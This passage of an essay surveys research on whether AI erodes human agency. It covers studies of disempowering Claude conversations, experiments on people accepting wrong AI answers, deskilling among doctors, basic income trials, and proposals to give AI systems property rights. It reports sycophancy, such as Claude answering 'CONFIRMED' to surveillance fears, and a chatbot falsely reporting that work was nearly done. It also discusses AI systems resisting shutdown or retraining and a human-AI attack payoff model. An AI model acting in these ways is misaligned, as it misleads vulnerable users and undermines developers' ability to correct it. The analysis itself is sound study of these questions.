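They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave her believing that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species, but the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but, being short of time, ask the assistant to draft her public comment and submit a text that doesn't express her position. The opposite errors would also disempower her, for example if the assistant persuaded her to overvalue land that really is scrubland.

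The definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she is able to do. The woman who sent in the wrong comment could still have written her own. The definition also leaves out how much power a person has over her circumstances. Raz's man in the pit need not count as situationally disempowered, since he knows he is in a pit, knows what he cares about and scratches his ear when he wants to. A low rate of situational disempowerment would therefore be good news about people's judgement, but it would not show that their judgement makes much difference to their lives.

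Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this with the potential a doctor has to disempower a patient by controlling her access to medicines and shaping how she understands her own health. That potential exists even if the doctor never misuses this power.

### What the conversations contained

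A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no obvious bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. For example, occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion on a question of values counts as mild, while telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a mental health crisis.

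AI systems were thus judging whether AI systems undermine people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues made this less circular by comparing the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater could call every moderate case severe and still meet it. The first filter also missed a little over 10% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise.

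Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean roughly 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

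The rates vary widely by topic. Software development made up about 40% of all use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for society and culture and for health and wellness. Ana uses her assistant for her own affairs, so these higher figures are probably a better guide to her case than the overall average. However, they include many moderate cases, such as someone who regularly asks what to do about significant but isolated decisions.

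In most of the flagged conversations about reality, Claude agreed too readily; it rarely made things up. When some users described ordinary technical glitches as signs of surveillance, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built larger theories on that. In conversations about values, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave confident verdicts on someone it knew only from their account. Others asked for complete messages to send to romantic interests, and Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users generally asked for all this, and few pushed back on what they got.

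Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual harm. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (around 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (around 270). Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still held the beliefs that had led them to do so. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of someone adopting value judgements that were not their own, but this is also the kind of change a person would be least likely to notice and report.

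They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went badly, and because they analysed each conversation separately. That seems right for regretted messages but less certain for false beliefs, because a model reading a transcript can't check whether a user's former partner is following her.

### Rising rates and approving users

The two findings most open to dispute come from a different dataset. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

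The increase came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users' move towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates rose within those topics too. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, programmers have less reason to complain about bad code, and personal conversations then make up a larger share of the rated ones. In that case the rate would rise even if nobody was relying on Claude more than before. The increase is fairly weak evidence that people are handing over more of their judgement each year, because the data can't separate these explanations.

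Second, users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of potential. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret.

Perhaps people enjoy agreement and quick answers, and don't notice the drawbacks until later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings might "reflect a robust human desire to defer", in which case an assistant that kept handing decisions back would override what its users want. Personal conversations might also attract warmer ratings than technical ones, but this is less likely because the pattern was consistent across topics. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that asked them to consult their own values.

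This matters because developers use human ratings to train assistants. They typically train a preference model to score replies by how much people would like them, then use the scores to adjust the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies did not much raise or lower the share of disempowering ones. This is better than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means that standard training of this kind would do little to remove the problem.

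All of this concerns one company's product, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The company's employees had access to conversations that an outside researcher could not have obtained, and they published findings that don't flatter their employer. Outsiders can't check the underlying data, but they can repeat the method elsewhere because the prompts are public.

### Feeling more capable

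People might also approve of these conversations because the conversations help them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people, 18 in the United States, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Germany. The main participants were daily chatbot users. Google sponsored the research and employed several of the researchers, although 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product. Between April and June 2025, participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Twelve of them gave a second interview.

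They most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives. They described gains in five areas: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and finding their way through institutions. A parent in Singapore said that a chatbot had taught them enough about their son's autism to question the clinicians, and added, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control". Ana's assistant could give her this sort of help with the benefits office if it explained its work as well as doing it.

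These gains seemed to matter more than mistakes. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had already helped her leave a religious cult and taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Sal, a medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice, said trust "can't be broken because I never had it in the first place".

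It's hard to say how much of this gain was real. A repaired door is easy to verify, but nobody could measure Rhonda's percentages. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her higher pay, which might have come anyway. Beacock and colleagues did not test whether participants had become more capable, and they don't report how many of the 51 felt that they had. People who get nothing from a chatbot presumably don't become daily users, so a sample of daily users is bound to contain many satisfied ones. The researchers acknowledge that some gains may be illusory or may leave people with weaker skills later, and that interviews cannot establish causes. The interviews do support the view that people keep using AI partly because it makes them feel capable, whether or not they are.

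The largest perceived gains came from people whose lives were least stable. Angela, who was working several jobs and had lost a parent, called her chatbot her advisor and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with close friends and a secure position, used AI for paperwork and felt that it changed little else. Sharma's group found that the potential for disempowerment rose with users' vulnerability, so the two studies might be describing many of the same people. A rater reading Angela's conversations could have flagged the assistant for passing judgement on her partner, while Angela felt that a friend was helping her to act. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the partner was like and whether Angela still endorsed her decision to leave a year later.

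Participants rarely felt any more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor in Germany, said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." People can apparently feel much more individual agency without feeling any more collective agency.

### Accepting wrong answers

Rhonda and Sal knew about the mistakes they forgave. Several experiments suggest that people often accept AI mistakes without noticing them.

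Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

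The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. The gap between the two AI conditions is large by convention (Cohen's h of 0.81, against a threshold of 0.8). Participants with AI consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

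Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem, where the person's own reasoning still directs the work.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit made participants less accurate overall, but the accuracy of heavier chatbot users still depended on whether the chatbot was right. In the third, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents per correct answer, entry in a lottery, and feedback after each puzzle on whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. But they solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

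These experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing looks the same in the data as one who copied the answer without thinking. The feedback in the third experiment makes the results harder to interpret, because it both gave people a reason to be careful and revealed that the chatbot was unreliable. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary for managers, repeats the researchers' claim that AI is now as influential in decision-making as intuition and deliberation, but experiments with seven puzzles per person can't support a claim that broad.

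Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit that they don't know, which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI advice would nearly always be wrong.

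In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The table shows the results of the third experiment, for participants with no money at stake, next to those from Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Experiment | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Correct answers, AI set to be wrong | 45.8% | 31.5% |
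| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Confidence out of 100, AI right about half the time | 65.3 | 77.0 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | Confidence out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, those with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. Without AI, people facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the money, but the two effects were largely independent. The result was much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. That version is probably the closest to ordinary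 life, since search engines already put AI summaries above their results.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results, since the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, because the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia might reasonably expect one to know about a film, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best policy. The participants' confidence is harder to justify. People who were right one time in ten rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, so they apparently treated an answer they had just read as something they knew.

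These were also single sessions with small questions and small payments. Over several months, Ana might learn which of her assistant's answers to distrust. But she would need to find out when it had been wrong, and users rarely have a set of correct answers to check against.

### When losing a skill matters

Short experiments show what people do while the AI is available, but not how long use affects their own abilities. A team led by Krzysztof Budzyń studied this in 2025 among doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. An important measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can turn into cancer.

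As The Decoder reported, the researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI, some before they began using AI routinely and some after. The detection rate for growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large. In an analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were about 31% lower after the doctors began working with AI.

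Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he guessed that the doctors had partly come to rely too much on AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months, such as in workload, could explain some of the drop. The result is a warning sign, but the study covered one procedure and one AI system, which is far from enough to show that AI generally erodes expertise.

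Losing a skill doesn't always reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, so they still know where they are and can go where they want. On this view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

By the same test, the Polish doctors' loss matters whenever the AI is off, because they then see less of what is in front of them. While it is on, they resemble the sailors more, provided the AI finds what they would have found and they can still recognise its mistakes. How much the loss matters therefore depends on the tool's reliability and availability, which the user often doesn't control.

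The GPS comparison is a little too reassuring because it covers only how well someone is doing now. Reversibility depends on what she could do if the tool failed or its owner withdrew it. The US Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Not every sailor needs the skill, but someone on the ship probably should have it. A sailor can also see a coastline where her GPS shows open water, but few of the decisions people now hand to assistants have such an obvious check.

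If Ana forgets how to calculate payroll deductions, she loses very little, because software does it well and she no longer has the job. If she forgets how to judge whether a budget suits her, she may not notice when the assistant's budgets stop suiting her, because noticing takes the same skill. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors spot abnormalities, which is much easier to test than this kind of judgement. To run a comparable study of people like Ana, researchers would have to ask them to plan a month without an AI assistant, once before they start using one and again after a year or two. Some months later, researchers would have to ask them which plan they would rather have lived by.

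## Do people need resources of their own to stay agents?

Even if Ana has kept her judgement and can see that the assistant's plan is wrong for her, she can act on that only if she can afford to turn the plan down. Economic independence means holding enough resources, securely enough, to refuse an offer or an order. Most people in industrial countries have relied on wages for whatever independence they had. Ana's money now comes from one office, which changes whom she can refuse.

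### The power to say no

The idea has a long history in republican political thought, from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions. Republicans opposed domination, and they thought poverty was one of the most common ways people fell under another person's power. James Harrington wrote in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that a man who cannot live on what he owns must be a servant, and he concluded that servants should not be citizens. Thomas Paine instead wanted to give everyone some property. His *Agrarian Justice* (1797) proposed a fund, financed by a tax on inheritances, that would pay people fifteen pounds at 21 and ten pounds a year from age 50.

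In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), Karl Widerquist argues that people are free when they can refuse to work for others and still meet their basic needs. Someone without property can't do this, because other people already control the land and materials she might have lived on. Widerquist thinks society therefore owes her an unconditional income. Philippe Van Parijs defends a broader kind of freedom in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He wants people to have the means, as well as the right, to do whatever they might want to do. He therefore argues for the highest basic income an economy can sustain, even for people who would rather surf than work.

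The two views call for different payments if AI makes an economy much richer. Widerquist's standard has a threshold, so a payment that covered Ana's needs would meet it however rich everyone else became. Van Parijs's standard would require her payment to grow with the economy. Otherwise she might be able to refuse any job but have no hope of outbidding the owners of AI for a house, a lawyer or a political campaign.

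Nobody is fully independent, since even a rich person needs farmers and electricians, but people are less dependent on each person when they rely on many. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that a tradesman lives off hundreds of customers, so he owes something to all of them but does not absolutely depend on any one. Having a single source of income is therefore more dangerous than having a small income from many.

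### What a fallback is worth

A wage pays the rent, and it also comes with some bargaining power because the employer needs the work. Income from another source may not come with that power, which is easy to overlook because people have had the two together.

Suppose Ana's former employer wants her back for a month to find errors in the new payroll software, and the deal would be worth 100 to the two of them together. Each has a fallback, meaning what they would have if they failed to agree. In a simple case like this, the bargaining theory that John Nash published in 1950 gives each side its fallback plus half of whatever remains. If *a* is Ana's fallback and *e* is the employer's:

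Ana's share = a + (100 − a − e) / 2

If neither side has a fallback, each gets 50. If Ana has 40 coming in regardless and the employer has no fallback, 60 is left to split, and she gets 40 + 30 = 70. But if the employer can cancel the 40, she can't rely on it when she needs it, so it is no longer a fallback and she gets 50 again. If she thinks there is an even chance that the employer would cancel it, and she cares only about the average result, her fallback is worth 20 and she gets 60.

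Some economists would dispute the 70. In 1986, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky distinguished what people receive while they are still bargaining from what they would get by walking away for good. On their view, a threat to leave for 40 isn't credible when Ana is already being offered 50, so the 40 helps her only if it arrives while she holds out, as strike pay does. A monthly transfer would arrive in time, but a payment she could claim only after a final refusal would not.

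Whether the transfer counts as Ana's own resource also depends on whom she is dealing with. A private employer can't normally stop her payments from the state, so they strengthen her position against every employer. The payments don't help her against the benefits office if it orders her to move to another town.

Automation improves the employer's fallback. Suppose better software lets the employer get 80 without Ana. If she has no fallback, her share falls to 10. If she has her 40, the two fallbacks add up to more than the deal is worth, so there is no deal. She can still refuse, but the employer loses nothing when she does. A transfer can replace her wage income, but it doesn't restore her ability to make the employer worse off by refusing.

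### People who already live without ordinary jobs

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who don't work or wouldn't need to. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of AI that could put many more people in that position. The studies mostly measure wellbeing rather than control, so they are only indirect evidence about agency.

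Losing a job against one's will does lasting harm. After plants closed in Denmark, mortality among the workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite a strong welfare state. Unemployed people's day-to-day mood holds up fairly well because they have more leisure, but they become less satisfied with their lives and their mental health suffers. Psychologists disagree about why unemployment does this. Marie Jahoda thought people missed the structure, status and shared purpose of work. David Fryer blamed the lack of money, which restricts what people can do and makes it hard for them to plan. An Australian comparison partly supported both explanations, though financial strain was the strongest predictor of how people felt.

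Unemployment is a close analogy for someone like Ana as long as most of her neighbours still have jobs. The analogy would weaken if nearly everyone stopped working, because British research suggests that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or others of the same sex in the region, are also out of work.

Retired people do much better. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. But between 20% and 30% of workers feel they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to, even after researchers adjust for income, earlier health and type of job. One study found that mothers' wellbeing depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes, and that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst. Chan and colleagues conclude that choosing to leave work matters a great deal.

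This is probably right, but choice can't explain everything. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, they became much more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had not chosen to lose their jobs, and reaching retirement age did not give them a choice. The difference was that nobody expected them to work any more. Comparing Ana to retirees also makes her situation look better than it is, since most retirees have had a full career and many have savings. Even with these advantages, early retirement appears to cause some cognitive decline.

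Lottery winners come closest to real independence, since nobody can take the prize back. Across studies in the United States and Sweden, 85% to 89% of them kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones, where the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Swedish winners often took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. This is roughly what the bargaining example would lead us to expect, since a good fallback improves the terms of a deal without necessarily ending it. But the analogy is limited in an important way because the winners' jobs still existed, whereas Ana could use a prize to buy time and comfort but not to get a job in payroll.

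Financially dependent spouses are closer to the case in which the other party can cancel the 40. Women with their own money find it easier to leave unhappy marriages, but having it does not make women who are satisfied with their marriages more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%. Dependent spouses are in most ways better placed than Ana, because many do work that the household needs and a court can divide the property if the couple separates.

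The Gulf states are a national-scale example of dependence. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. These jobs were secure, well paid and undemanding, and people in them reported high wellbeing. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities. When citizens objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, as might a government funded by AI. But these were monarchies with limited political freedom long before the price fell, so their response can't show what a democracy would do.

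Chan and colleagues infer that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, could create dependence that erodes agency, but their evidence suggests a narrower conclusion. Pensioners often depend on the state as heavily as people in the Gulf states do, and most of them do well. Dependence itself seems to matter less than how easily someone can stop the money and whether the recipient has anything else to live on.

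### What unconditional cash has changed

The review excludes basic income trials because most participants kept working or looking for work. These trials are still the best evidence on what people do with unconditional money.

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund it. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, ran a national trial among unemployed people, who kept the payment if they found work. A German charity paid for a smaller trial that the research institute DIW Berlin helped evaluate. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly to whole villages.

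| Trial | Payment | Effect on work | Choice and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years, 1,000 people | About 1.3 hours a week less; employment 2 points lower | More interest in starting a business; no improvement in job quality |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years, 2,000 people | About six more days of work in the second year | More confidence in their future and in their ability to influence things |
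| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years, about 120 people living alone | No clear change in hours | More saving and more changes of job; a stronger sense of autonomy |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22 a month per adult for two or twelve years, or about $500 at once, 195 villages | No overall fall; a shift from wage work to self-employment | More new businesses, especially with the longer promise or the single payment |

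The fear that people would stop working seems exaggerated, though the American recipients worked a little less. The effects on choice are positive but less certain. In Finland, the results on confidence come from a phone survey that only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and satisfied people may have been more likely to respond. The American recipients could afford to wait for a better job, but on average they didn't find one.

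The Kenyan trial is the most useful here because it varied how long people could rely on the money. Banerjee and colleagues compared the villages after about two years, when people promised two years of payments and people promised twelve had received the same monthly amount. The two groups differed only in what they expected to come next, and those with the longer promise did more to build up businesses. A single payment, which nobody could later withhold, also worked better than the short promise. This suggests that people plan around money they believe they will keep. If so, an insecure transfer might support Ana without letting her build anything.

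The charities and governments that funded the payments in these trials asked for little except survey answers, and they did not threaten to stop paying anyone who disagreed with them. The trials also took place in economies where paid work was still worth doing. They can show what people do with a fallback, but not how secure that fallback would be if someone had a reason to remove it.

### Who could take it away

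In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals for sharing wealth once artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most human work. They rank the proposals by how much control people would have over the capital as well as its income. A more direct test of economic independence is who could take the benefit away.

| Arrangement | Who could withdraw it | How |
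|---|---|---|
| State transfer | A legislature, for everyone; an office, for one person | A budget vote or a failed review |
| Share in a public fund | A legislature or the fund's managers | Spending the dividend on something else |
| Private capital | A legislature, a court, company insiders or the owner herself | Tax, seizure, dilution or a bad sale |
| Guaranteed computing power or AI agents | The provider, or a state that controls it | Cutting off, slowing or altering the service |

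Basic income is the best known of these proposals. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have both endorsed it, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both a basic income and a wealth tax would be necessary if AI replaced most labour. Basic income is also the easiest of the proposals to cancel, though Trammell and Ho think it could last because rich taxpayers can make each other pay. If one cheats, the others fund the courts that punish him, partly because they would be punished too if they stopped paying. The weakness is that the poor take no part in this arrangement. By the same logic, robot owners might maintain a custom of giving money away, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

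Through a public fund, the state owns shares in companies and can pay the dividends to citizens. It keeps its shares even if a company moves abroad, whereas it might lose the ability to tax that company. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and residents received $1,022 each. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal, so politicians could not easily spend it, but residents had no secure right to the fund's earnings.

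Universal basic capital would give the assets to people directly. The United States has begun a very small version. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028, and the child normally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. At a 7% annual return, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by then. Someone would need $500,000 in capital to draw $20,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate.

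Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy it with their basic income. They give three possible reasons: people might save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else, and small investors may be unable to buy into private companies. But people who receive shares can sell them too cheaply. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs for very little. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also give owners less control over what they own.

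The newest proposal is to guarantee access to AI itself. In 2024 Altman suggested universal basic compute, which would give each person a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or give away. The case for this is reasonable if people's AI assistants do most of their bargaining. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Someone with a weak assistant might therefore lose a little in each of thousands of negotiations she never sees.

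Someone could withdraw this benefit with less notice than any of the other three. A government has to pass a law to cut a pension, but a provider could make Ana's assistant slower or less loyal overnight. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) represents the problem as a gap between what an AI delegate pursues and what is good for the person it acts for. A provider could widen that gap without closing Ana's account. If she ran a model on her own hardware, nobody could switch it off remotely, but it would gradually fall behind the systems it negotiated against.

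Ana would be safer with modest amounts from several of these sources than with the same total from one, provided that no single body could cancel them all. This is Smith's point about the tradesman and his customers. She would still lack the other half of what wages gave people, the ability to impose a loss on others by refusing to cooperate. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme remedy that they admit may sound cartoonish. Each citizen would own some valuable machinery, with a device that lets her redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then withhold capital as strikers withhold labour. In the bargaining example, if Ana could lower the employer's fallback from 80 to 0 while keeping her own at 40, she would be back at 70. The scheme would also give millions of people, and anyone who hacked their devices, the power to wreck equipment that others depend on.

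### Would property still protect its owners?

All of this assumes that people can keep what they own. There is a good argument that capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. Today, even employers with plenty of money struggle to hire exceptionally talented people, who are scarce, hard to recognise and often uninterested in the job. If AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run another copy of it. People who own capital could then achieve more with it, and people who have only their labour to offer would achieve less.

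According to *Dos Capital*, forecasts of lasting private fortunes assume that people will remain the main owners, that they will keep investing sensibly in a world full of minds better than theirs, and that everyone will respect property claims of any size indefinitely. *On owning galaxies* rejects the last assumption outright, and attributes the belief that today's shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination.

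Owners could also lose their position without anyone stealing from them. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people after AGI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. Their wealth was in land, while the growth was in factories and railways. They could not easily invest in everything that might grow, because much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet. They also could not tell exactly what each new venture was worth, so they could not capture all of its gains, and newcomers built fortunes from the rest.

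Some readers of that essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and were told in response that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning families still live on their rents. Another reader argued that AI could differ from the industrialists because it might work entirely for its owners. Aristocrats would presumably have kept their share of the economy if they had owned half of the capital and half of all industrialists and workers had been entirely devoted to enriching them. How well the comparison holds therefore depends on whether AI systems reliably serve their owners. The comparison also gives more reason to worry about collective influence than about economic independence, because an aristocrat whose share of the economy shrank from a tenth to a thousandth could still refuse any job.

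Outright seizure is the greater danger. People who neither work nor fight would have little leverage over anyone who tried to take their property, and their political rights might not last. One reply to *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose protecting people by also giving property to capable AI systems whose goals differ from people's. Under present law such a system owns nothing, and its developer can shut it down or retrain it at will. The system therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike before it can. An earlier version of the article gives payoffs for this conflict, which form a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it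 gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A treaty against attacking would not help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest ordinary contracts instead. People might sell an AI system some computing power in return for a new vaccine. The system would need property rights so that others couldn't take its earnings, and the right to sue over harm so that people couldn't replace their offers with threats. In the model, each trade earns each side only 3, but trade can continue, while an attack ends it. After 1,667 rounds of peaceful trade, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have from a successful attack.

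Salib and Goldstein use illustrative figures and leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less. They remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that holds only for very patient traders. If each round is worth a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, even endless trade is worth at most 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the two sides could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a year, they could hardly discount it at all. Fear that the other side will attack soon has the same effect as impatience. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, since neither side would want to be the only one to hold back.

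People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to buy work even from someone who is worse at everything. An AI system's time might be so valuable that it would rather leave some tasks to people. This can keep people and AI systems trading, but it doesn't guarantee that people's wages would cover food and rent. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose are "not a panacea".

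Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that people could keep their property even if they had no labour or anything else to offer AI systems. He compares their position to that of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make all property less secure, and people would then stop working and investing. AI systems with property of their own would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. Assadi adds that if AI systems could keep their wages, companies would have to build systems that wanted to repay the cost of training them, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment.

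Assadi acknowledges that his argument would fail in two cases. A single AI system that could overpower everyone would have no other owners to reassure, and a group of systems that coordinated almost perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. He considers both unlikely, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, but that is a personal estimate and much of his case depends on it.

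A further difficulty is that seizing property can frighten all owners or only those targeted. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Other landowners did not conclude that property in general was no longer secure, and many bought the land from him. AI systems might likewise treat "humans who produce nothing" as a category that could never include them. Assadi's best reply is that this line would be hard to draw in an economy where people and many kinds of AI system had long owned property together, and where some AI systems might expect to become obsolete too.

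The monasteries also help answer the objection that monks own nothing and yet are not objects of management. A monk did not need private property, because he could live on what his house held in common. But he did need that common property to be safe from outsiders, and the king's officers took it in about four years. So resources of one's own need not be private wealth. A share in common property could do as well, if no outsider could end it and the other members could not easily expel anyone.

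Legal protection for property would not help Ana now, because she has none. She would first need someone to give her a share, or to win one by voting and campaigning with others. They would have a better chance of winning it while employers and governments still need many of them.

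## Can people still plan for the long term when AI systems do the planning?

A secure income would give Ana time, but she would still have to decide what to do with it. Learning a trade, raising a child and paying off a house all take years, and people manage them by deciding some things now and leaving others for later. An AI system might soon make those decisions better than she can. Whether she would lose anything by letting it plan for her depends on what plans do for a person.

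### What plans are for

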